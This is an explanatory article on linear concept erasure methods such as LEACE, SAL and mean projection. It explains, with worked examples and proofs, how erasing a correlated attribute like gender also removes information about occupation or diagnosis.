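# What linear concept erasure removes besides its target when attributes are correlated

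## Erasing an attribute from a neural representation

A neural network converts an input, such as a sentence or an image, into a vector called a representation, which is often several hundred numbers long. Later layers or separate classifiers use this vector instead of the raw text or pixels. Linear concept erasure is a family of methods for editing representations so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen attribute from them. Researchers erase attributes to stop a hiring classifier from relying on gender, to keep a medical detail out of shared data, or to find out whether a model relies on a particular property.

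When the target attribute is correlated with another in the data, as gender is with occupation, erasing gender can also remove information about occupation. Gender may still be recoverable by other means.

### A picture in two dimensions

Suppose a network represents each biography by two numbers, so that each biography is a point in a plane. The horizontal number is 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons. The vertical number is 1 for women and −1 for men. There are ten biographies, five of nurses (four women and one man) and five of surgeons (one woman and four men).

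Gender and occupation are both concepts, meaning properties of the input that could change while others stay fixed. A label is the recorded value of a concept in a dataset, and researchers can fit an eraser only to labels. Here gender is the erased attribute and occupation is the retained attribute, the one we want to keep. Their association is the statistical dependence between them. In this example, four in five nurses are women, compared with one in five surgeons.

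A probe is a classifier trained to predict a label from representations. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results to a constant and predicts the label from the sign of the total. In this picture, it can correctly predict the gender of all ten people from the vertical coordinate alone.

The class mean is the average point of everyone with the same label. It is (0.6, 1) for women and (−0.6, −1) for men, so an arrow from the men's mean to the women's points up and to the right, towards the nurses. Covariance expresses the same tilt numerically. It is the average, over everyone, of a coordinate's deviation from its mean multiplied by the label's deviation from its mean. With women coded as 1 and men as 0, gender has a covariance of 0.5 with the vertical coordinate and 0.3 with the horizontal one, although the horizontal coordinate records only occupation.

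An eraser is a map applied to representations to make the erased attribute's label unpredictable. The simplest kind is a projection, which flattens the plane onto a line. It moves every point parallel to the arrow between the two means until the point reaches the line that crosses the arrow at right angles. The direction of movement is the projection's kernel (what it sets to zero), and the line is its range (where its outputs lie).

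| People | Number | Point before | Position on the line after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, nurses | 4 | (1, 1) | 0.34 |
| Men, nurses | 1 | (1, −1) | 1.37 |
| Women, surgeons | 1 | (−1, 1) | −1.37 |
| Men, surgeons | 4 | (−1, −1) | −0.34 |

Both class means are now zero, so a linear probe fitted by logistic regression, the usual method, gives all ten people the same score. This is linear guardedness, meaning that no linear predictor of the label achieves a lower training loss than a constant guess. A threshold set by hand at zero would still classify eight of the ten people correctly.

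The erasure also reduces the distance between the mean nurse and the mean surgeon from 2.3 to 1.1. Deleting only the vertical coordinate would have left them 2 apart, but the horizontal coordinate would still have predicted gender. Collateral removal is the loss of information about a retained attribute caused by erasing another attribute.

### Gender and occupation in Bias in Bios

Most of the experiments on text use the dataset from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which contains 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers searched for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). They removed the opening sentence so that a classifier has to predict the occupation from the rest. They took a binary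 gender label from the pronouns, and acknowledge that it leaves out people who do not fit it. Later copies of the dataset differ slightly in size because some pages are no longer online. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), for example, used 393,423 biographies.

The share of women varies enormously. *Balancing the Scales* (2024) gives counts for every occupation, and the percentages here follow from them.

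| Occupation | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 3,689 | 289 | 93% |
| Nurse | 17,236 | 1,735 | 91% |
| Teacher | 9,768 | 6,428 | 60% |
| Physician | 19,579 | 18,986 | 51% |
| Professor | 53,290 | 64,820 | 45% |
| Attorney | 12,494 | 20,113 | 38% |
| Software engineer | 1,089 | 5,817 | 16% |
| Surgeon | 1,972 | 11,301 | 15% |
| Rapper | 136 | 1,271 | 10% |

In *Bias in Bios*, gender and occupation are strongly correlated for nurses and surgeons, but the association is weaker over the whole dataset. *MUtE* (2026), an erasure paper that still uses the dataset as a benchmark, calls its gender-occupation correlations "severe". *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports that predicting gender from occupation alone is right 62% of the time. Always guessing "man" would be right 53.9% of the time, according to the proportions listed for LabHC's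 public copy of the data. Professors make up almost a third of the biographies, and their gender split is close to even.

Neither gender nor occupation determines the other. A surgeon can be a woman, and a biography's pronouns can be changed without changing any other word. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from biographies, swapped the gendered words and left the remaining text alone. The predicted occupation changed for between 4.6% and 12.2% of biographies, depending on the kind of representation. They caution that a biography with swapped pronouns is not the one the same person would have had as another gender, since much else about their life might differ.

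The association between gender and occupation depends on the sample. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) resampled training data so that the share of women in a group like the nurses could change from 90% to 50% or 10%. The ranking of bias-reduction methods depended strongly on such conditions, so results from the original mix may not hold for others.

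### Why people erase attributes

The oldest motive for erasing an attribute is fairness. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a classifier on simple word counts and found that it correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. The share of a class's true members that a classifier finds is its true positive rate (TPR), and the difference in this rate between two groups is the TPR gap. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of the surgeons the classifier found, so a recruiter using it would have made an existing imbalance worse.

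Deleting names and pronouns from the text narrowed the gaps but did not close them. In a sample balanced by occupation and gender, classifiers could still predict gender from the cleaned text with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Too many ordinary words correlate with gender to delete them all, so editing the representation instead of the text looks attractive.

Privacy is a newer motive for erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers hospitals that share representations of chest X-rays instead of the images. The recipients need the representations to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. But the representations can also reveal whether a patient has a chest tube, and so has had invasive treatment, which is more than the hospital agreed to disclose. Chest tubes are strongly associated with pneumothorax, so the difficulty is the same as with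 gender and occupation.

Researchers also use erasure to study models. A probe may predict a property from a representation with high accuracy even though the network doesn't use that property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore erased the property, let the rest of the network run and measured how its behavior changed. They found that high probe accuracy was a poor guide to whether the network used the property. Precision matters most in this use of erasure, because removing other information along with the target can lead researchers to a wrong conclusion about what the model relies on, whereas in a hiring system it reduces accuracy somewhat.

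### From gender directions to LEACE

Early work on erasure used word embeddings, which represent single words as vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that these embeddings produced gendered analogies, pairing "nurse" with "surgeon" and "interior designer" with "architect". They computed the main directions of the differences between word pairs such as "he" and "she", then removed those directions from words that ought to be gender-neutral. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued that this hid the bias but left the gender information in place.

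Adversarial training tries to remove the attribute while the network is being trained, rather than editing its vectors afterwards. A second network learns to predict the attribute from the first network's representations, and the first is trained to make the second fail. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that the second network's accuracy could fall to chance during training, while a new classifier trained afterwards on the same representations did substantially better than chance.

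Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues went back to projections with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until no linear classifier can predict the attribute.

Three alternatives appeared in 2022. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) introduced R-LACE, which jointly optimizes a projection of fixed rank and a linear predictor of the attribute, with opposing objectives. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) proposed spectral attribute removal (SAL), which removes the directions that covary most with the attribute. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) introduced mean projection, which slides representations along the arrow between class means, as described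 above. For an attribute with two values, SAL and mean projection are equivalent.

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, then proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when the class means are equal, and gave a formula for the smallest edit that makes them equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) remains a common reference point, and He and colleagues used it as their main eraser in November 2026.

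In later work, *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) keeps linear guardedness but tries to preserve the information the task needs. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also aim to protect against nonlinear classifiers. He et al. stay with linear erasure and apply the constraint separately within each task group.

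### What a fall in task accuracy can mean

The occupation classifier often becomes less accurate when it is refitted (trained again) on representations of the biographies with gender erased. This drop in accuracy combines three different losses, so it may not measure either the accuracy given up for fairness or how much the classifier relied on gender.

The classifier may have been using gender itself to predict occupation. When nine in ten nurses are women, a pronoun is a real clue, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that classifiers use such clues to separate occupations with otherwise similar descriptions, such as physician and surgeon. The edit is meant to remove this part of the accuracy, so its loss should not count as damage.

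Collateral removal is the loss of other information that is correlated with the erased attribute. A mention of a surgical residency does not establish a person's gender, but it is correlated with being male across the dataset. Erasing gender can therefore also erase the residency's trace in the representation, just as it removed part of the distance between nurses and surgeons in the picture. The classifier then loses legitimate evidence about occupation.

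Some erasers also delete far more dimensions than necessary. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from BERT, an early language model, twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions and still left some of the information behind, while LEACE deleted only 17 dimensions. For gender in the biographies, R-LACE needed to remove one direction and INLP about a hundred. Haghighatkhah and colleagues reproduced INLP's wider effects on word embeddings by adding random projections to their own single projection, which suggests that many of INLP's later projections had little to do with gender.

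Excess deletion is the easiest of these to detect. As a control, Belrose and colleagues erased a random subspace of the same size, and their language models' performance barely changed. This rules out the size of the edit as the explanation for any larger drop from erasing the target, but it does not rule out collateral removal, because a random direction has no particular tendency to align with a correlated attribute.

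Distinguishing collateral removal from reliance on gender is harder, because both follow from the same small edit and both should largely fade in data where gender and occupation are independent. Swapping the pronouns in the text helps somewhat, since it changes the most explicit gender cues and leaves the description of the work alone. If the swap hardly changes the predictions but erasure sharply lowers accuracy, reliance on those cues is a poor explanation for the drop. Comparing erasers also helps. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from language models with SAL and with LEACE, SAL hurt the models much more. They concluded that SAL alone would have led them to overestimate how much the models depend on that information.

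## What linear guardedness guarantees

SAL and LEACE can both achieve linear guardedness, but SAL can do more harm because this condition only determines which directions an eraser must delete. It does not constrain the rest of the edit or involve any attribute other than the erased one.

### The definition

X is the representation, a random vector of d numbers, and Z is the label. With k classes, Z is a list of k numbers, all zero except for a 1 marking the class. A linear predictor computes the scores b + AX, where A is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. A loss function L assigns a penalty to each combination of scores and true label, and training means choosing the A and b that minimize the expected penalty.

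In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues consider every non-negative loss that is convex in the scores, which means that the loss at the average of two scores is never more than the average of the two losses. Logistic regression minimizes a loss of this kind. X linearly guards Z if, for every such loss, no other representation X′ would leave the best linear predictor worse off. In symbols, X maximizes

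min over A, b of E[L(b + AX′, Z)]

A predictor can always ignore the representation by setting A to zero, so no representation can push this minimum above the loss of the best constant guess. Belrose and colleagues prove that five conditions are equivalent:

1. X linearly guards Z.
2. For every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor.
3. The mean representation of every class equals the overall mean.
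4. Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every coordinate of Z.
5. Every linear predictor gives all classes the same average score (statistical parity).

Condition 5 is called statistical parity, but it is weaker than what fairness research usually means by that term, which is that a classifier makes a positive decision equally often for each group. In the picture of ten biographies, the women's and men's projections both average zero, as condition 5 requires. But a threshold at zero would still accept four of the five women and only one of the five men.

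### From equal means to no gain

The proof that condition 3 implies condition 2 uses Jensen's inequality: the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average input. Take any linear predictor and apply the inequality within class i, whose mean representation is μᵢ:

E[L(b + AX, i) | Z = i] ≥ L(b + Aμᵢ, i)

In words, the predictor would do at least as well on class i if every member sat exactly at the class mean. Now suppose that all the class means equal the overall mean μ. The right-hand side becomes L(b + Aμ, i), and averaging over the classes gives

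E[L(b + AX, Z)] ≥ E[L(b + Aμ, Z)]

The right-hand side is now the loss of a predictor that outputs the same scores, b + Aμ, for everyone. So for any linear predictor, some constant predictor does at least as well.

This holds in the picture even though a threshold classifies eight of the ten people correctly. Suppose we use each person's position on the projected line as a score for "woman". The eight correctly classified people are only 0.34 from zero, with a logistic loss of 0.54 each. The male nurse and the female surgeon are 1.37 from zero on the wrong side, with a loss of 1.60 each. The average loss is 0.75, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving everyone even odds. Shrinking the scores toward zero lowers the loss, but never below 0.69, so the best weight on the position is zero.

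Accuracy is not a convex loss, so the guarantee does not cover it. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, define guardedness with a tolerance, so a representation may lower the loss slightly below that of a constant guess. They point out that a classifier could then be perfectly accurate by always giving the correct answer a probability barely above one half, even though its loss would be almost that of a coin toss.

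Haghighatkhah and colleagues defined linear guarding as a state in which no linear classifier is significantly more accurate than always guessing the larger class. Mean projection can fail by that standard because a few outliers can pull a class mean away from most of the class's members. They also proposed a projection based on the Tukey median, a center that outliers affect less, and proved that it forces a minimum number of errors. That minimum is small, since their formula gives only 25 errors for two sets of 7,500 words in 300 dimensions. They also proved that in the worst case no single projection can improve on this by more than a constant factor, so a single projection can't provide a strong guarantee about accuracy.

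The same caution applies to AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. He and colleagues note that some scores can still be informative by this measure when the means are equal. In the picture, position on the line ranks a random woman above a random man 64% of the time. But a logistic probe trained to its optimum on the same data gives everyone the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 50%.

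Cross-entropy, the loss used in logistic regression, is enough on its own to prove the converse, that condition 2 implies condition 3. At the best constant predictor, the slope of the loss with respect to a class's weights is proportional to the gap between that class's mean and the mean of all other examples. If there is a gap, a small change to the weights in the right direction lowers the loss, so a constant predictor can be optimal only when the means agree.

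Means and covariances are linked by a simple identity:

Cov(Xⱼ, Zᵢ) = P(Z = i) × (E[Xⱼ | Z = i] − E[Xⱼ])

In the picture, this gives the earlier covariances of 0.3 and 0.5. They are half of the women's mean of (0.6, 1) because half of the people are women. The covariances are zero exactly when the class means are equal.

### Which maps achieve it

An affine map multiplies the representation by a matrix P and adds a constant vector c, so r(x) = Px + c. Let C be the cross-covariance matrix, which lists the covariance of every coordinate of X with every coordinate of Z. Adding a constant does not change a covariance, and multiplying X by P multiplies the covariance by P:

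Cov(r(X), Z) = PC

So r(X) linearly guards Z if and only if PC = 0, which means that the kernel of P contains every column of C.

With k classes, this kernel needs at most k − 1 dimensions, because the entries of Z always add up to 1 and so the columns of C add up to zero. Erasing a binary gender label therefore removes one dimension, and erasing 18 part-of-speech tags removes 17.

In the picture, C points along (0.3, 0.5). Deleting only the vertical coordinate turns this into (0.3, 0), so the condition fails even though only the vertical coordinate encodes gender. This also explains why Ravfogel and colleagues had to repeat the projection in INLP. A classifier that uses the vertical coordinate is perfectly accurate here, but its direction differs from C's, so deleting the classifier's direction leaves some covariance.

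The condition places no restriction on the range. Once a map deletes the columns of C, it can send what remains to any subspace.

### How LEACE uses the free range

Belrose and colleagues use this freedom to change the representation as little as possible. Among all affine maps with PC = 0, they look for the one that minimizes E‖r(X) − X‖², the average squared distance between a representation before and after the edit. They derive a formula with five steps:

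1. Center the data by subtracting the overall mean, which gives x − μ.
2. Whiten the result by multiplying it by W, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of X. Every direction now has variance 1, and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. (If X does not vary in some direction, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.)
3. Project the whitened vector orthogonally onto the span of the columns of WC, which contains all of its covariance with the label. Call this projection Q.
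4. Unwhiten by multiplying by W⁻¹, which returns to the original coordinates.
5. Subtract the result from x.

Together these steps give

r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − μ)

The map satisfies the kernel condition. The columns of WC lie in the subspace onto which Q projects, so QWC = WC. The map therefore sends C to C − W⁻¹WC = 0.

No other affine map erases the label with a smaller edit. Each original coordinate is a weighted sum of whitened components, and we can choose the axes so that some components covary with the label and the others do not. Erasure must set the weights of the components that covary with the label to zero. Because the components are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the size of the edit is the sum of the squared changes to the weights, so the smallest edit leaves all the other weights unchanged.

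This argument applies to each coordinate separately, so LEACE also minimizes every weighted version of the squared distance. For example, weighting one coordinate ten times as heavily as another gives the same map.

The edit is the smallest only on average, so individual representations can still move a long way. It is also the smallest only among affine maps that don't use the label. Belrose and colleagues show that a smaller edit is possible when each example's label is available at the time of the edit. This edit shifts all examples in a class by the same amount, so that the class mean matches the overall mean.

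In the picture, the LEACE formula reduces to r(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 0.6x₂, 0). It moves every woman by (−0.6, −1) and every man by (0.6, 1), so it subtracts the mean of each person's gender. It doesn't need the gender label because the vertical coordinate determines gender exactly.

### SAL and mean projection

With two classes, mean projection deletes the direction of C. SAL deletes singular vectors of C, which are perpendicular to each other, and Shao and colleagues let the user choose how many. If that number equals the rank of C, the projection's kernel contains every column of C, so SAL guards the label exactly.

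Both methods therefore meet the same condition as LEACE, but with a different range. They are orthogonal projections, so their outputs are at right angles to the components they delete. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point in a given subspace, but this may not be the smallest possible edit, because linear guardedness does not determine the subspace and another one may be closer on average.

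Belrose and colleagues give an example with two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 at random, independently of the label. The second is the sum of the first coordinate and the label, which is also 1 or −1. Only the second coordinate covaries with the label, so the orthogonal projection sets it to zero, a mean squared change of 2. A better map replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first, a mean squared change of only 1. The copy carries no information about the label but keeps the part of the second coordinate that didn't depend on the label.

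The methods give the same result when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, because whitening then changes nothing. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that for a binary concept in such data, deleting the concept's direction is equivalent to applying LEACE.

Because of its range, the LEACE map can lengthen vectors, which an orthogonal projection never does. The male nurse's vector in the picture grows in length from 1.41 to 1.6. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to every layer of some language models, the vectors grew until the computation failed. They fixed this by mixing the LEACE matrix with the SAL matrix just enough to stop the total variance from growing. Any such mixture still guards the label, because a weighted average of two matrices that turn C into zero also turns C into zero.

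### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers linear predictors applied to the whole population in the data used to fit the eraser. On the projected line in the picture, the ten people fall in the order one woman, four men, four women, one man, so a nonlinear classifier with three cut points identifies everyone's gender. A linear classifier restricted to the nurses also succeeds, since the women are at 0.34 and the man is at 1.37. On new biographies, the class means will differ a little from the estimates. He et al. show that the remaining squared gap, measured after whitening, scales with the number of dimensions divided by the size of the fitting sample.

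Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that any claim of guardedness should state its strength. The claim could refer to any of four different results: equal means in a sample, the failure of one trained classifier, the failure of every linear classifier, or full statistical independence. Researchers often test only whether one trained classifier fails, and its failure is evidence about that classifier and its training.

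LEACE needs only the mean of X, its covariance matrix and its covariance with gender. Occupation does not appear in the optimization, so shuffling the occupation labels, or never collecting them, would not change the map. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), which studies edits to overlapping directions, describes damage to another task as a geometric constraint rather than a failure of LEACE, which "does not assume an unrelated task can always be preserved".

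### Why a small edit can lose a lot about occupation

Belrose and colleagues minimize the squared distance that erasure moves representations, to preserve as much useful information as possible. This is a sensible default when nobody knows how the representations will be used. But squared distance depends on variance, and representations can vary very little along a direction that contains all their information about occupation.

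Suppose a different network represents each biography by its length, coded as 1 or −1, and by occupation, coded as 0.1 for nurses and −0.1 for surgeons, with no coordinate for gender. Length is unrelated to both gender and occupation, but four in five nurses are still women, so the occupation coordinate covaries with gender and LEACE has to set it to zero. This removes all the information about occupation, even though the mean squared displacement is 0.01, about 1% of the total variance.

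Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, construct a similar case. To find out what a medical model learns from raw data beyond the features that experts extract, they remove what the raw data share with the experts' version. In their example, two of four raw features make up about 1% of the total variance and have a correlation of only 0.3 with their expert counterparts. Exact erasure still deletes them, because guardedness has no threshold below which a covariance can be ignored. Their own method sets such a threshold, so it keeps these features but loses guardedness.

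The effect is large in real representations too. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters trained BERT to recognize professors in samples from *Bias in Bios* where 90% of the men and 10% of the women were professors. They then erased gender and measured how much of the squared length of the covariance between the representation and the professor label remained. LEACE, which makes the smallest edit, kept 7%, and SAL kept 0.1%.

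An edit that changes the representations more can also preserve more of the other information in them. The table compares three maps for the ten biographies. All three have the same kernel, but the range can be chosen freely. The last map's range is chosen to keep the vector between the mean surgeon and the mean nurse fixed, which is the idea behind Holstege and his coauthors' method.

| Map | Mean squared displacement | Distance between mean nurse and mean surgeon |
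|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 2.33 |
| LEACE | 1.36 | 1.28 |
| Mean projection or SAL | 1.53 | 1.10 |
| Map that keeps the distance | 2.13 | 2.33 |

These distances matter to a frozen classifier because its weights were fitted to the original positions of the nurse and surgeon representations. The language models that SAL harmed more than LEACE did were frozen in this sense, since nobody retrained their later layers after the edit.

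Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier refitted without regularization (a penalty on large weights) makes identical predictions after any two projections with the same kernel. An invertible linear map converts the output of one projection into the output of the other, and refitting can compensate for that map by adjusting the weights. In the picture, the LEACE positions are the mean-projection positions multiplied by 1.17.

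Minimizing the displacement therefore preserves no extra information about occupation for a refitted classifier of this kind. The loss depends on how much information about occupation lay along the columns of C, which every eraser must delete to achieve linear guardedness.

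## Why the erased direction contains part of a correlated attribute

Erasing gender requires removing the direction of C, the covariance between the representation and the gender label. C usually points partly along the difference between occupations, even when the network represents gender and occupation in separate coordinates. The law of total covariance gives the size of its occupation component.

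### Covariance within and between occupations

Let Z be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let W be 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons. The share of nurses is q. The mean representation is μ₁ for nurses and μ₀ for surgeons, and the share of women is ρ₁ among nurses and ρ₀ among surgeons. Finally, c₁ and c₀ are the covariances between the representation and gender within each occupation. He and colleagues write the identity as

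C = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The terms with c₀ and c₁ are the within part, which averages the covariance within occupations. The rest is the between part, which would remain even if every nurse had the representation μ₁ and every surgeon μ₀.

The factor q(1 − q) comes from averaging over the two occupations. The nurses' mean differs from the overall mean by (1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀), and their share of women differs from the overall share by (1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀). For surgeons, −q replaces 1 − q in both expressions. Multiplying the two differences for each occupation, weighting by its size, and adding the results gives (μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀) times q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q², which equals q(1 − q).

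The between part points from the mean representation of surgeons to the mean representation of nurses. Its scale, q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀), is the covariance between the two labels, so it depends on the dataset, not the network. The between part is zero only if both occupations have the same share of women or the same mean representation. For the network that records only a biography's length and the person's occupation, the within part is zero, so the between part equals C.

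The chest X-rays that He and colleagues study show how large the between part can be in practice. Of 19,237 images, 3,196 show a pneumothorax, 1,423 show a chest tube and 1,253 show both. These counts fix the weights in the formula, whichever network produces the representations. The covariance with the tube label is the sum of three differences between means:

- 0.053 times the difference between patients with and without a pneumothorax
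- 0.040 times the difference between patients with and without a tube, among those with a pneumothorax
- 0.009 times the same tube difference among those without a pneumothorax

If the three differences were equally long, the largest component of the direction deleted to hide the tube would be the diagnosis itself.

With more than two occupations, the between part is a weighted sum of each occupation's mean representation minus the overall mean. An occupation's weight is its share of the biographies multiplied by the gap between its share of women and the overall share. In *Bias in Bios*, the weight is about 0.021 for nurses and only −0.003 for professors, although there are six times as many professors. The deleted direction therefore leans towards common, mostly female occupations and away from common, mostly male ones.

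### A worked example with noise

The picture of ten biographies had no noise, so occupation was still perfectly predictable after erasure. Adding noise makes the loss visible.

Let g be 1 for women and −1 for men, and let o be 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons. Both values of each attribute are equally common, and g and o agree with probability 0.8, as in the ten biographies. The representation is (g, o) plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate. Gender is now the first coordinate.

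Within either occupation, the gender label has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The gender coordinate differs by 2 between women and men, so its covariance with the label is 0.32. The occupation coordinate's covariance with the label is zero. For the between-occupation part, q(1 − q) is 0.25 and ρ₁ − ρ₀ is 0.6. The mean nurse and the mean surgeon differ by (1.2, 2). They differ in the gender coordinate because most nurses are women and most surgeons are men.

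| Part of the covariance | Gender coordinate | Occupation coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Within occupations | 0.32 | 0 |
| Between occupations | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.30 |

An eraser that achieves linear guardedness must delete the direction (0.5, 0.3). Only one dimension is left, and every eraser with this kernel keeps the same quantity in it, o − 0.6g plus noise. The noise now has a standard deviation of 0.58, because it combines the noise from both coordinates. The average value of this quantity in each group is:

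| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Surgeons | −1.6 | −0.4 |

After erasure, the best possible classifier labels people as nurses when the value is positive, and it is right about 80.2% of the time. Before erasure, the occupation coordinate alone gave 97.7% accuracy. Nearly all of this drop is collateral removal rather than the loss of gender information, since knowing everyone's gender exactly would have raised the original accuracy only to 98.3%.

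The errors fall mainly on people who fit the association. A typical female nurse has moved from 1 to 0.4, close enough to zero for noise to push her across it, and the classifier recognizes only 75% of female nurses. Male nurses have moved away from zero, and it recognizes 99.7% of them. A two-dimensional example from He and colleagues shows the same pattern. After LEACE, the task groups overlap only between members with both attributes and members with neither.

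The loss grows quickly as the association gets stronger. In this table, "typical" people are those whose gender and occupation fit the association, such as female nurses and male surgeons.

| Probability that gender and occupation agree | Accuracy for everyone | Typical people | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.6 | 96.1% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| 0.7 | 90.6% | 86.7% | 99.5% |
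| 0.8 | 80.2% | 75.4% | 99.7% |
| 0.9 | 66.0% | 62.3% | 99.8% |

If gender and occupation are weakly associated, erasing gender makes occupation only slightly harder to predict. When the two attributes agree 90% of the time, however, the erased representation predicts occupation much less accurately than gender alone, which would give 90% accuracy.

Erasing a binary label deletes only one of the hundreds of dimensions in a real representation, but repeating occupation across many dimensions doesn't fully protect it. Suppose the network repeats the occupation coordinate many times, with independent noise in each copy. Before erasure, averaging the copies gives almost perfect accuracy. After erasure, accuracy can't rise above 92.7%. Each copy covaries with gender, so every combination that survives erasure and still carries information about occupation must subtract 0.6 times the gender coordinate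 from the average copy, which brings in the gender coordinate's noise. The loss disappears only if the network also represents gender with very little noise.

The strength of the association determines how far a single deleted direction tilts towards occupation. But if the erased attribute has many components, they can span the whole space, as the four expert features do in the example from Tello Ayala and colleagues, and then the strength of the association makes no difference.

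### Gender within each occupation

The erased representation still contains gender. Its mean is zero for both women and men overall, but within each occupation men score 1.2 higher than women on average. Among nurses, a random man scores higher than a random woman 93% of the time, compared with 99.8% on the gender coordinate before erasure.

Applying the covariance formula to the erased value shows how both facts can hold. The within part is −0.192, because men score higher in each occupation. The between part is 0.192, because nurses score higher than surgeons and are mostly women. The eraser has made the two parts sum to zero, which is all that linear guardedness requires. He and colleagues prove that this cancellation is unavoidable if the attributes are associated and the mean representations of the two occupations still differ.

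### Why refitting gives the same result for every range

LEACE, SAL and mean projection have the same best accuracy, 80.2%, as Holstege and colleagues' theorem on refitting without regularization implies.

The proof is short. Let P₁ and P₂ be two projections with the same kernel. A projection changes x only by removing something in its kernel, so x − P₂x lies in the kernel of P₂. It therefore also lies in the kernel of P₁, which means that P₁(x − P₂x) = 0, or

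P₁x = P₁(P₂x)

The output of P₁ is thus a linear function of the output of P₂, and vice versa by the same argument. The two refitted classifiers therefore minimize the same loss over the same set of possible predictors. With a loss such as cross-entropy, which normally has a single best predictor, they make the same predictions, even on new examples.

The range matters again when the weights are frozen. Suppose a recruiter's classifier labels people as nurses when the occupation coordinate exceeds 0.5, a cautious cutoff, and keeps that cutoff after the edit. In the worked example, every eraser turns the occupation coordinate into a multiple of o − 0.6g plus noise, but the multiple depends on the range. The last row of the table shows SPLINCE, which Holstege and colleagues designed to preserve the covariance with the retained label.

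| Map | Multiple | Nurses found | Surgeons labeled as nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 84% | 0.1% |
| Mean projection or SAL | 0.74 | 44% | 2.6% |
| LEACE | 0.91 | 51% | 4.1% |
| SPLINCE | 1.56 | 64% | 8.7% |

After SPLINCE, the classifier correctly labels more nurses but mislabels more surgeons. Changing the cutoff after any of these edits would reproduce the results of the others, so none of them preserves more information about occupation. With more dimensions, the range can also change the relative weights a frozen classifier gives to different pieces of the remaining evidence, so a new cutoff may not be enough to make the results match.

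The range also matters under regularization, because a classifier needs larger weights to use information that the eraser has scaled down, and the penalty grows with the weights. In the example, the weight vector must be 2.1 times as long after mean projection as after SPLINCE to produce the same scores, which makes the usual squared penalty 4.5 times as large. The classifier may then produce smaller scores or rely more on other coordinates. Holstege and colleagues report that the gap between erasers vanishes as the penalty shrinks.

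On the chest X-rays, the difference was already negligible with ordinary settings. He and colleagues compared SPLINCE and LEACE using refitted linear classifiers with a weight penalty and inputs rescaled to equal variance, and the two erasers' AUROCs never differed by more than 0.009. So if a refitted classifier performs poorly after LEACE, switching to another eraser that deletes the same direction is unlikely to help much.

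### Noise in the fitted direction

So far C has been the true covariance, but in practice researchers estimate it from a sample. In *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough*, Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026) work out how much estimation error weakens erasure. They consider two sources of data whose means differ by an unknown shift, such as recordings of the same night's sleep by two devices, and ask how much of the shift a linear map can remove from new data.

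Mean projection, SAL and LEACE have the same kernel here, so on average they leave exactly the same share of the shift behind, although LEACE can move new data further than the orthogonal projections do. (It guarantees the smallest edit only for the data used to fit it.) In d dimensions, the share of the squared shift that remains is about

d / (d + κ)

where κ is the number of pairs of measurements multiplied by the squared shift, divided by the variance of the noise in each coordinate. With 64 dimensions and a shift as large as that noise, removing half of the squared shift takes 63 pairs, and removing three quarters takes 190. With the 768 dimensions common in language and image models, removing 90% would take about 6,900.

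Detecting that the sources differ is much easier than removing the difference. With 256 dimensions and κ = 128, a statistical test detects the shift 99.9% of the time, but the best map that deletes one direction leaves about two thirds of the squared shift. Aimoldin and colleagues assume equal noise in every direction for their exact formula, but they prove that orthogonal projection does no worse when the same total noise is spread unevenly.

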